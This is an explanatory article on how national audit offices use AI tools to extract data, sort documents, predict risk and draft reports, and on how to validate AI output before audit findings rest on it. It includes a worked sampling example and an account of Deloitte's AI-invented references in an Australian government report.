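The tool that turns documents into tables uses computer vision to find specific information in files such as PDFs. An auditor can then sort or add up figures that would otherwise take weeks to copy. But if an auditor extracts six items from each of 500 contracts and the tool gets 99% of items right, about 30 items will be wrong. If the mistakes are independent, they will affect about 29 contracts, or 6%. One missing decimal point could matter more than all the other mistakes combined, so the auditor should check the largest amounts as well as a random sample.

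To group texts by topic, GAO uses a technique that looks for words that tend to occur together. In thousands of comments on a proposed housing rule, "deposit", "landlord" and "refund" might form one group and "mould", "damp" and "repairs" another. Auditors don't have to define the topics beforehand, which is useful when they don't yet know what people are complaining about. The groups can mislead, though, because a comment that praises the rule and one that attacks it may use the same words, and the software can absorb a rare but serious complaint into a larger group.

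At the European Court of Auditors, auditors first define categories, and a language model then assigns thousands of EU-funded projects to them using descriptions in several languages. Emanuele Fossati, who heads the court's work on AI strategy, writes in ECA Journal that sorting so many projects precisely by hand would be impossible. Auditors use the categories to choose better samples. If the model puts a project in the wrong category, the project may be missing from the group from which auditors draw their sample.

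Estonia's audit office has tested a similar method on government orders. According to Nõuakas, the models sorted them with near-perfect accuracy and people only had to verify the result. He doesn't give the exact accuracy rate or the number of orders.

### Searching past work

An ordinary language model is not trained on an office's unpublished files, so offices use retrieval-augmented generation to search those files. Software first searches the office's documents for relevant passages, then gives them to the model along with the question. An auditor could ask what the office has recommended about housing benefit since 2020 and get a short answer with links to the reports.

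ChatTCU, the assistant that Brazil's TCU built for its staff, connects a language model to the court's information in this way. At least five offices in EUROSAI's working group run models with publicly available weights in environments they control, so confidential files don't go to an outside company. This requires suitable computers or a secure government cloud, and people who can maintain the system.

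The search can fail before the model starts writing. If the software finds a recommendation from 2021 but misses the 2024 report that withdrew it, the answer will be out of date, even though it is fluent and supported by a real document. Auditors can test for this by asking questions they already know the answers to.

Choosing a supplier can also raise a question of independence. The European Court of Auditors considered AI tools from the European Commission, whose other software it already uses but which is also the main body it audits. Jorg Petrovič, the member of the court responsible for its AI strategy, said that auditors sometimes don't want to share what they are doing with the body they audit, at least not early on. The court chose Microsoft's Copilot and keeps a local tool for more sensitive work.

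### Comparing documents

The European Court of Auditors has given the clearest example of AI saving time. When the Commission proposed rules in 2025 for the EU's next long-term budget, the court wanted to know whether the proposals took up its earlier recommendations. Staff used an AI tool to compare all the recommendations and draft laws in less than 48 hours. Fossati estimates that people would have needed weeks.

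This comparison was only preliminary, and the auditors still had to check the evidence in detail before the court published its opinions in early 2026. A fair measure of the time saved would include that checking. It would also count how often the tool wrongly marked a recommendation as taken up by the Commission, and how often it missed one that the Commission had taken up in different words.

The Netherlands Court of Audit used AI in a now-completed audit to examine whether the government might be paying businesses to save energy in ways the law already requires. Dutch law requires about 107,500 businesses and institutions to take energy-saving measures that pay for themselves within five years. The auditors wrote in INTOSAI Journal that they "relied heavily on AI" to analyse the data and map the overlap between this requirement and government subsidies.

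The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Very limited overlap between energy saving obligation and financial incentives* (2026) reports that four of 17 schemes overlapped with the obligation. In the worst year, 2023, the overlap cost between €9.6 million and €51.4 million, at most 4.7% of what the schemes cost. The court could not be more precise, mainly because the minister doesn't know which businesses the obligation covers, information that AI could not supply.

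Comparing the names of measures would not have been enough to find the overlap. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's full report in Dutch, *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?*, some schemes exclude businesses subject to the obligation or measures that may be mandatory, and others set conditions that differ from those for mandatory measures. An AI tool would find too much overlap if it ignored these conditions, and too little if it failed to recognise the same measure under two names. The court's summary of its findings doesn't mention AI or report these error rates, so readers can't tell how much the tool contributed to the result or how reliable it was.

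### Predicting risk

A risk prediction tool helps an office decide which organisations to audit by scoring each one on features such as late accounts or a sudden rise in grants. The OECD found that audit institutions were exploring such models to identify bodies at higher risk of financial distress or of breaking the rules. GAO's tool for searching grant recipients' audits also predicts areas of risk, although GAO doesn't say how accurate the predictions are.

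Like an agency that scores tenants, the office also needs to check a random sample of low-scoring bodies. Full audits are expensive, so the office could add only a few each year, and the evidence would build up slowly.

### Drafting and office assistants

Generative assistants are probably the AI tools that most auditors notice. They summarise meetings, translate documents and improve the wording of drafts. Most of the offices in Nõuakas's survey that had built AI into their audit work reported particular success with these text tasks. He warns that assistants included in office software may work poorly in smaller languages, and that offices may choose them for convenience rather than because they suit the task.

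The European Court of Auditors started with 120 Copilot users in January 2025. More than half of its staff had access to generative AI by the time it adopted its *ECA AI Strategy 2026-2030*, which set a target of early 2026 for everyone else. The court has also built a tool that checks whether footnotes follow its rules, and it plans an assistant to do a first review of draft reports.

The footnote checker does a simpler job than the review assistant, but it is easier to trust because the court has written rules for footnotes and anyone can check whether the tool applied them. There is no such rule for deciding whether a draft report has overlooked the most important problem.

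### Agents

The European Court of Auditors is testing an AI agent that helps auditors check public procurement. An audit programme contains questions that auditors answer from the evidence. To prepare the agent, auditors collect the relevant laws, manuals and evidence, and rewrite each question as instructions. They then review the agent's answers and revise the instructions until the answers are good enough.

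The rewriting takes skill because experienced auditors leave many steps unstated. For example, the question "Did the authority treat all bidders equally?" might become an instruction to list the award criteria in the tender notice, list those in the evaluation report and point out every difference. The agent would still miss unequal treatment that left no trace in either document, such as a phone call to a favoured company.

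Fossati calls the early results impressively consistent and correct, but he gives no figures. The court wants to shorten the analysis and perhaps check more procurement files. It planned further tests for later in 2026.

Audit offices disagree about how soon AI agents will matter. The Swiss Federal Audit Office considers them relevant to public auditing now and has published lessons from applying them. An article in INTOSAI Journal about the Swedish National Audit Office's approach is more cautious. According to the article, people confuse practical uses of AI with visionary ideas such as autonomous agents, which makes AI seem complex and even intimidating to many auditors.

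### Indonesia's data platform

Indonesia's audit office, BPK, has described AI-supported audits on a much larger scale. The bodies it audits include more than 1,000 state-owned enterprises, subsidiaries and related companies in energy, banking, transport and other industries. The government plans to reduce that number to around 200.

The BPK's data platform, BIDICS (BPK Big Data Analytics), includes a tool called AIDA (Artificial Intelligence for Data Analytics). In *Driving Value And Impact*, BPK officials Wuryantiningsih and Irawan explain that auditors collect the data and decide what to look for, then a separate data team processes the data and builds dashboards. The auditors use the results to choose where to test. They have looked for unusual ticket cancellations at transport companies, loans that banks restructure repeatedly, and power plants with unexpectedly high operating costs.

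Auditors can download some data directly from ministries and local governments through a system called e-audit. Khaq, Suryadnyana and Indra argue in *Strengthening BPK's Independence* that this makes auditors less dependent on the bodies they audit. Direct access does make it harder for an agency to delay or edit what it hands over, but the data still come from the agency's own systems and can include false entries.

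In 2025 the BPK used AIDA to plan an audit of fuel subsidies. The data included about 1.23 billion sales of subsidised liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). The analysis found incomplete and incorrect records, subsidised gas that went to people outside the target group, and customers whose consumption was above normal limits. The auditors then planned to visit the agents and outlets with the most anomalies. High consumption might mean that someone was reselling subsidised gas, or that several households had bought it under one name. Wuryantiningsih and Irawan therefore call these results tentative until auditors have verified them in the field.

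A second audit in 2025 covered about 4.1 million home loan records at one bank. The BPK combined them with data from the population register, the employment insurance agency and the state electricity company, whose customer file has nearly 87 million records. AIDA grouped borrowers by risk. Auditors prioritized large outstanding loans, groups in which more than 12% of lending was in serious arrears, and loans that the bank had approved unusually quickly.

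They then read documents, interviewed people and visited houses. Some borrowers did not have the job stated on their application, and some were unemployed or students. Some loans were in another person's name. In other cases the property developer was paying the instalments, which hid the risk that the borrower could not pay. Several houses stood empty long after the loan application, which may mean the buyers were fictitious.

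Linking the data was useful because the bank's own records might show nothing wrong with such a loan if a developer pays every instalment on time. Comparing the borrower's stated job with the insurance records could reveal a problem. But a mismatch can also be innocent, since the borrower may have changed jobs or an employer may have failed to register them.

Wuryantiningsih and Irawan stress that AIDA identifies risks but does not produce findings. They believe it makes audits faster and detects patterns that traditional methods may miss. Both claims are plausible, since nobody could read a billion sales records. But they don't report how many loans the analysis flagged, how many of those the auditors checked or how many turned out to be bad. Without these numbers, nobody outside the BPK can calculate AIDA's precision. Even with these numbers, its recall would be unknown, because the auditors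 concentrated on the risky groups.

### What Indonesian auditors say

A staff survey suggests that most auditors at the BPK, Indonesia's audit office, had not yet used AI in their audits. Gattang, Priasukma and Nugroho surveyed 100 of their BPK colleagues, of whom 90 were auditors and the rest had taken part in audits. Only 30 had used AI in an audit. They used ChatGPT more than any other tool, including any built by the BPK, though some mentioned BIDICS or Copilot. The survey seems to date from around 2024, so the number of users is probably higher now.

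The respondents could name several obstacles:

| Obstacle | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Auditors don't understand AI well enough | 72 |
| Lack of regulation | 58 |
| Doubts about reliability | 43 |
| Lack of infrastructure | 43 |
| Privacy | 31 |
| Objectivity | 19 |
| Transparency | 11 |

Surprisingly few respondents mentioned privacy, even though the most common tool was an outside company's chatbot. An auditor who pastes a bank's loan file into a personal account may be disclosing confidential data. The lack of rules may also be more serious than its second-place ranking suggests, because most users had taught themselves to use the tools.

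The survey supports only rough conclusions. Gattang and colleagues report that 86 people, or 82.7%, expected AI to make audits more efficient, which implies 104 respondents instead of 100. They also report that 1% of the 30 users had learned about AI through other media, which is less than one person. These benefits are also expectations, and 70 of the 100 respondents had not used AI in an audit themselves.

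### Systems that Indonesia and the UK have announced

The BPK's next system is AIFOR, short for Artificial Intelligence Forecast Audit. Nyoman Adhi Suryadnyana, a board member who co-wrote the article on the BPK's independence, announced the system on 3 August 2026. *Mulai 2027, BPK Bakal Pakai AI untuk Sistem Audit* (Simanjuntak, 2026) reports that the BPK hopes AIFOR will improve its recommendations and intends to assess whether their quality is rising.

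The BPK already uses AI in audits through AIDA. Suryadnyana said only that it would try AIFOR next year, although according to the article's headline the BPK will use AI in its audit system from 2027. He did not explain what AIFOR will forecast or which data it will use. A system that predicts which programmes will overspend would need very different tests from one that predicts which recommendations ministries will ignore.

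The UK's National Audit Office says its own use of AI has so far been low-risk, early and uneven. In 2026-27 it plans to roll out Copilot, map its processes and test AI in selected audit and office tasks. It expects a few uses to show evidence of better productivity, quality or insight that year, and wants to extend successful tools to more teams between 2027 and 2029. It has a separate timetable for auditing the government's AI.

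One weakness of the plan is that the office intends to start measuring costs, performance and benefits in 2027-28, a year after it expects the first evidence of value. If it doesn't record how long tasks take and how many mistakes reviewers find before it introduces Copilot, it will have nothing to compare the later figures with.

### How far the offices have got

The offices differ in what they have put to use, but also in what they count as evidence that it works.

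| Office | In use or already tried | Planned or in testing | Published evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Five tools, mainly for text | Three prototypes and two concepts | A list of "potential benefits" |
| European Court of Auditors | Generative AI for staff; sorting projects; comparing documents | Procurement agent; assistant for reviewing drafts | One comparison in under 48 hours; staff feedback on productivity |
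| Indonesia's BPK | AIDA in audits of state-owned enterprises | Trial of AIFOR in 2027 | Examples of problems found, without totals |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | AI analysis in the energy audit | | A completed audit, but no separate result for the AI |
| Estonia's audit office | Test of sorting government orders | AI in its data warehouse | "Near-perfect accuracy", without a figure |
| National Audit Office | Approved tools for low-risk tasks | Copilot for staff; tests in selected tasks | Measurement to begin in 2027-28 |

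The BPK has probably gone furthest in using AI to decide where auditors look, and GAO explains most clearly which of its tools are finished. Size and money explain some of the differences between offices. The European Court of Auditors has a team of ten for data analysis, IT audits, AI and automation, while GAO, according to Petrovič, has more than a hundred people in its research department.

Data problems are a common obstacle to using AI. The OECD lists fragmented data systems, limited technical expertise and uneven infrastructure among the main barriers. Marco Barros Lourenço, the director responsible for technology at the European Court of Auditors, says the court's data are scarce and scattered across different systems. Even a more powerful model can't compare records that an audit office can't obtain or link.

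### Has anyone measured the benefits?

The offices have only rough figures for the time AI saves. In a survey at the European Court of Auditors, staff said that Copilot could increase productivity by up to 20%, which was a main reason for giving it to everyone. This figure is the users' own estimate of the best case.

Checking the output also reduces the time AI saves. Suppose a summary saves an auditor 40 minutes of reading but takes 15 minutes to check, for a gain of 25 minutes. If one summary in 20 contains a mistake that takes five hours to correct later, corrections add an average of 15 minutes per summary, and the gain falls to 10 minutes.

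Fossati thinks the benefits are hard to measure because people use AI in different ways and audit work has no standard output. He recommends looking at changes in how auditors work instead of abstract indicators. The court's AI steering committee nevertheless decided to define indicators for its investments and their benefits. Managers need some figures to decide what to pay for, but the number of people who open a tool would be a poor measure.

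A controlled trial would be better than either approach. In ECA Journal, Braun and Kantarci of the accounting firm PwC Luxembourg cite a randomised experiment with 100 professional auditors, in which access to their firm's own AI improved documentation and shortened tasks. An audit office can run such a trial while it introduces a tool, by choosing the first users at random and comparing their work with that of colleagues who don't have it yet. Once everyone has the tool, there is no comparison group. The European Court of Auditors could have run a trial when it started with 120 users, and the UK's National Audit Office still could if it introduces Copilot in stages.

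None of these offices appears to have published how many errors its tools missed or how many false alarms they raised. The European Court of Auditors came closest when it tested an AI tool on files with deliberate mistakes, which the tool detected. Judging that result requires knowing how many mistakes the files contained and how many correct passages the tool also flagged. For example, if the tool found ten out of ten, it could still miss up to about a quarter of such mistakes in general, at 95% confidence.

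The BPK could measure AIDA's errors with little extra work. For each home loan that auditors check, they could record whether AIDA flagged it and whether they found a problem. They could also check 300 randomly chosen loans that AIDA did not flag. Even if all 300 were in order, up to 1% of the unflagged loans could still be bad. If each of the bank's 4.1 million records is one loan, as many as 41,000 could be bad, so the BPK might want a larger sample. The audit offices of Germany, Austria and Switzerland peer-reviewed the BPK in 2024, and the next reviewers could ask to see these counts.

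## When can an audit finding rest on AI output?

A finding can rest on AI output if the auditors have measured how often the tool gets the task wrong, kept a record of what it did, and checked enough of the output against the original documents. They need to do much less of this when they use the output only to decide what to examine, because the finding then rests on their own examination.

### Leads and evidence

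Indonesia's auditors used AI to flag suspicious home loans and then visited the houses. If the AI flags a sound loan, the auditors waste a trip but don't publish a false finding.

If an audit office uses a language model to label an agency's contracts, and reports from those labels that 15% break the procurement rules, the labels are the evidence, because nobody has read most of the contracts. The labels therefore have to be as relevant and reliable as any other evidence.

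Auditors can start treating a lead as evidence without noticing. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which Britain's audit regulator wrote for audit firms, gives the example of a tool that finds and summarises leases in a set of contracts. An auditor might mistake the result for a summary of the entire contracts and never look for other obligations. If auditors investigate only the loans that a tool flagged and then report that all the others were in order, their conclusion about the others rests on the tool.

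Auditors need to validate a tool because they cannot tell from a fluent answer how often such answers are wrong. They also need to keep a record of its use, because the same prompt may produce a different answer next month. Jorg Petrovič of the European Court of Auditors told ECA Journal that the prompts, the model's step-by-step reasoning and the results should all be part of the audit evidence. The prompts and results are probably more useful than the stated reasoning, which may not show how the model reached its answer.

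The reviewer must be able to open the source and understand it. The FRC lists five faults in language model output: invented information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. A reviewer who looks up every citation in a summary will catch the inventions and probably the distortions, but has to read the document itself to notice an omission.

In separate guidance, the FRC accepts that auditors may document less about a research tool if they check all its output against the sources it cites.

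### GAO's rules and what is still missing

GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, requires a person to review AI-generated content before it informs one of the office's own audits. The content must also be based on verifiable sources, and staff must disclose it. The strategy doesn't specify whether they must tell their supervisors, the audited agency or the readers of the report. The shorter version on GAO's website requires review and verifiable sources but doesn't mention disclosure.

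For every AI system that informs a published finding or recommendation, GAO will also require staff to document where the data came from, each step that changed them, and any outside company's system that processed them. GAO says AI cannot replace "first-hand evidence and direct observation" from site visits and the people involved.

Much of this is still a plan:

| Part of the strategy | Position in August 2026 |
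|---|---|
| A council to oversee AI use | Exists, with an updated charter |
| A public list of AI uses | Exists |
| A process for reviewing proposed uses | Exists; GAO is expanding it |
| The framework for documenting data sources | Not yet written |
| Validation of AI-generated data as part of GAO's standard reliability checks | Not yet added |
| Cost and performance limits beyond which GAO would consider stopping a tool | Not yet set |

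GAO also lists a human review policy and a standard for verifying facts in AI output among its key documents, but does not say whether either is finished. The same list includes the framework for data sources, which GAO has not yet created.

GAO rates its own maturity in five areas. The rules for AI output, which matter most for findings, fall under data and infrastructure, which GAO rates "foundational", the lowest of three levels. It rates the other four areas "developing", the middle level. GAO deserves credit for publishing this assessment.

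The UK's National Audit Office and the European Court of Auditors have less specific rules. The National Audit Office has seven principles, under which its use of AI should be transparent, high-quality, data protected, valuable, explainable, ethical and secure. The European Court of Auditors' *Artificial Intelligence strategy* sets broad aims and leaves the details to annual work programmes.

| | GAO | National Audit Office | European Court of Auditors |
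|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Review before use | Oversight in proportion to the risk | Human judgement stays central when AI drafts observations |
| Reliability | Verifiable sources | Validation and testing; others can challenge the output | People check that the output is complete, unbiased and based on reliable sources |
| Openness | Disclosure | Open about when and how it uses AI | Tells audited bodies about AI data analysis "whenever necessary" |
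| Record | Data sources, changes and suppliers | No specific contents | Prompts, reasoning and results, according to Petrovič |

The National Audit Office wants its AI pilots to focus on "learning and defensibility" and plans to update its guidance and quality checks. Its existing quality management system also covers AI in financial audit, which is a regulated activity. France's Court of Accounts has adopted two practical guides for auditors on generative AI, according to the State Audit Office of Croatia's *Two guides on generative artificial intelligence*.

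None of the three offices in the table sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of outputs to check. GAO's rule on human review is also unclear about how much a person must review in large tasks. When a model sorts 10,000 contracts, the office saves little time if a person has to review every label, but a review of only the final table is almost useless. Checking a random sample of the labels is a sensible compromise.

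### Sorting 10,000 contracts

In a fictional audit, an agency has 10,000 contracts that each require three bids or a written exemption. A language model reads the files and labels 1,500 contracts non-compliant and 8,500 compliant.

Before this run, the auditors write down exactly what counts as a bid and an exemption, and refine the model's instructions on 100 contracts that they won't use again. They then keep the instructions and the model version unchanged. When it tested AI on audit checklists, the European Court of Auditors found that wording matters a great deal, so an error rate measured with one set of instructions doesn't apply to another.

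The auditors next draw 300 contracts at random from those labelled non-compliant and 500 from the rest. They shuffle the 800 files and remove the labels. Two auditors independently read each file and decide whether the contract complies.

They disagree on 40 of the 800, so they agree on 95%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, especially when most contracts are fine. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

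kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each auditor calls about 32.5% of the files non-compliant, they would agree on about 56% of the files by chance. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

A third auditor, who also hasn't seen the labels, settles the 40 disputes and writes down the reasons. If 25 of them are about whether an email counts as a written exemption, the definition is unclear. The office's lawyers should decide whether it counts, and the auditors should then apply that decision to every sampled contract with such an email, including those the first two auditors agreed on. If the model's instructions also have to change, the auditors should rerun the model and test it on a new sample.

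The final results are:

| Model's label | Contracts | Checked | Found non-compliant | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | 1,500 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 1,200 |
| Compliant | 8,500 | 500 | 20 (4%) | 340 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 260 | 1,540 |

The model's total of 1,500 was nearly right only because the roughly 300 contracts it wrongly flagged almost offset the roughly 340 it missed.

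The office can report that about 1,540 contracts, or 15%, broke the rule, with a 95% interval from roughly 1,390 to 1,690. Beside that figure, it should state that a language model sorted the contracts, that auditors checked 800 of them, and that 20% of the "non-compliant" labels and 4% of the "compliant" ones were wrong. Its working papers should contain the model's instructions and version, all 10,000 labels and both auditors' decisions.

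This finding rests mostly on the 800 contracts that people read. The model divided the contracts into two groups, which made the estimate more precise. The margin of error is about 155 contracts either way, compared with about 240 for a simple random sample of 800.

The validation supports a claim about the total, but not about any particular contract. One in five contracts the model labelled non-compliant was compliant, so auditors must read a contract before they name it or its supplier in a report. The agency should also see the contracts judged non-compliant before publication, since it may have an exemption that is missing from the file.

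A tool's test result from one audit does not automatically carry over to the next. The FRC suggests that firms consider retesting a tool after an update that materially changes its performance, before a materially different use, when problems appear, or after some time has passed.

### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting and audit firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and government policy. Its report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and papers that don't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported.

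Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the code. But after the review was finished, Deloitte's staff also used generative AI for two publishing tasks. They asked it to shorten a summary of a court case and gave it a list of sources and some draft citations to complete and format. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors and missed others.

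An outside welfare academic found the errors and took his concerns to a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that two books cited under her name did not exist. Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have discovered this by looking for the books.

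The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references without disclosing that AI had caused the errors. It demanded back the final instalment, A$97,587 of a contract worth about A$440,000, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) found that the corrected version had dropped more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes. Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, later apologised and accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025).

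Deloitte maintains that the errors don't affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true of the code analysis, which doesn't depend on the footnotes, but it is harder to accept for claims the footnotes were supposed to support. An academic quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* noticed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones. This suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source.

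Rudge, the academic who raised the alarm, considered the false quotation worse than the invented papers because the report was effectively an audit of the department's legal compliance, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

The Australian Department of Finance has since changed its standard contract documents for consultants. Agencies can now forbid consultants to use AI or allow it on the condition that they use only approved systems, check the quality of the output and keep detailed records. The Oberon Review reported that the government also planned clauses making contractors fully responsible for their work, whether or not they use AI. In December 2025, the department was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question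 Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

These rules would have helped only if somebody had checked the references. Deloitte had already instructed staff, through policies and training, to compare AI output with its sources. Fortune (2025) reported a similar problem in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

Audit offices could make the same mistake because their staff use similar assistants to edit drafts. Ioanna Metaxopoulou, the director responsible for audit quality control at the European Court of Auditors, told ECA Journal that errors like those in the private audit sector could severely damage the court's reputation. Using AI to format citations is riskier than it may look, because any tool that can alter a reference can alter the evidence for a finding. Before publication, someone who didn't write the draft should open every source and find the passage that supports the claim.

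### Confidential files and legal challenges

Audit offices often hold tax records, medical files and commercial secrets that they are not allowed to send to an outside company, so some run AI models locally. Petrovič warns that locally managed systems tend to be less up to date than commercial ones.

If an office tests a commercial model on published contracts and then runs an older local model on confidential ones, the test doesn't show how often the local model is wrong. The office has to test the local model on a sample of the confidential files. Secure hosting doesn't make output accurate. Deloitte ran one of the tools it used for the citations in a private cloud to keep its clients' information confidential.

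If an agency or supplier challenges a finding, the audit office is safest when the finding doesn't depend on AI output. If an auditor has read a contract and found no bids or exemption, the contract is the evidence, and it hardly matters whether AI flagged it for review. This is especially important in countries where an audit court can penalise individual officials, because an estimate that 15% of contracts broke the rules doesn't prove that a particular official broke them.

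An agency can more easily challenge an estimate for a whole group. It may ask which model the office used, what instructions the model received and who checked the labels. The office should record the answers in its working papers. Labels from a new run can't replace the saved ones, because the auditors tested only the saved ones.

### When auditor and agency use the same model

If an agency and its auditors use the same language model to check the agency's contracts, both may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would wrongly look like confirmation.

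Suppose 1,000 contracts break the rules and each side's model misses 10% of them. If the mistakes are independent, both models miss only about ten contracts. If the models are identical and receive the same instructions, both could miss the same 100.

The FRC recommends having one language model review another's work where appropriate, because models may differ in their abilities and biases. It says even the same model can provide a meaningful review if given different instructions. But models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, so auditors should measure how often they make the same errors.

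The 800 contracts that people have already read can be used to test whether two models make independent errors. If each model is wrong on 40 contracts and the errors are independent, both should be wrong on about two of the same contracts. If both are wrong on the same 20, the second model adds much less than it seems to. People can also share a model's misunderstanding, but they are less likely to repeat its errors if they read the original file without seeing its answer.

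Independence also depends on who controls the tool. Deloitte analysed the employment department's code with a ChatGPT-based tool that was licensed to the department and hosted in the department's own cloud account. There is no sign that the department interfered, and the arrangement may have helped keep the code secure. But a reviewer in this position should repeat some of its tests on a system that the reviewed body doesn't control.

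The European Court of Auditors wants to adapt some AI tools from the European Commission, which it audits, but use its own library of prompts. Sharing tools saves public money, but separate prompts wouldn't remove errors that come from the model itself.

### The cost of refusing AI

Auditors who refuse to use AI also miss violations. Reading all 10,000 contracts at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, far more than most audit teams have. In 400 hours, auditors could read 1,600 contracts chosen at random and would find about 250 that broke the rules. If they instead read 1,100 of the contracts the model labelled "non-compliant" and 500 of the others, they would find about 900.

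Checking every contract instead of a sample matters most for rare and serious cases. If officials secretly owned the companies that won 20 of the contracts, a random sample of 1,600 would include only about three of them. A model that compared every contract with the company register might find most of them, and the auditors could then investigate each one.

The FRC accepts a version of this argument. It may be reasonable to tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole is still less likely to reach a wrong conclusion than it would be with the alternatives. An AI-based check of every item can provide less persuasive evidence about each one than the traditional procedure it replaces, as long as auditors don't overstate what it proves.

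This argument strongly supports using AI to find cases, but only weakly supports publishing its output unchecked. Auditors who want only the total number of non-compliant contracts can get a reasonable estimate from a random sample without AI. Neither people nor models can tell from the files alone whether a contractor did the work. A file can contain three bids, a signed contract and a paid invoice for a road that nobody built. An office that saves hundreds of hours on reading should therefore spend some of them on site visits.
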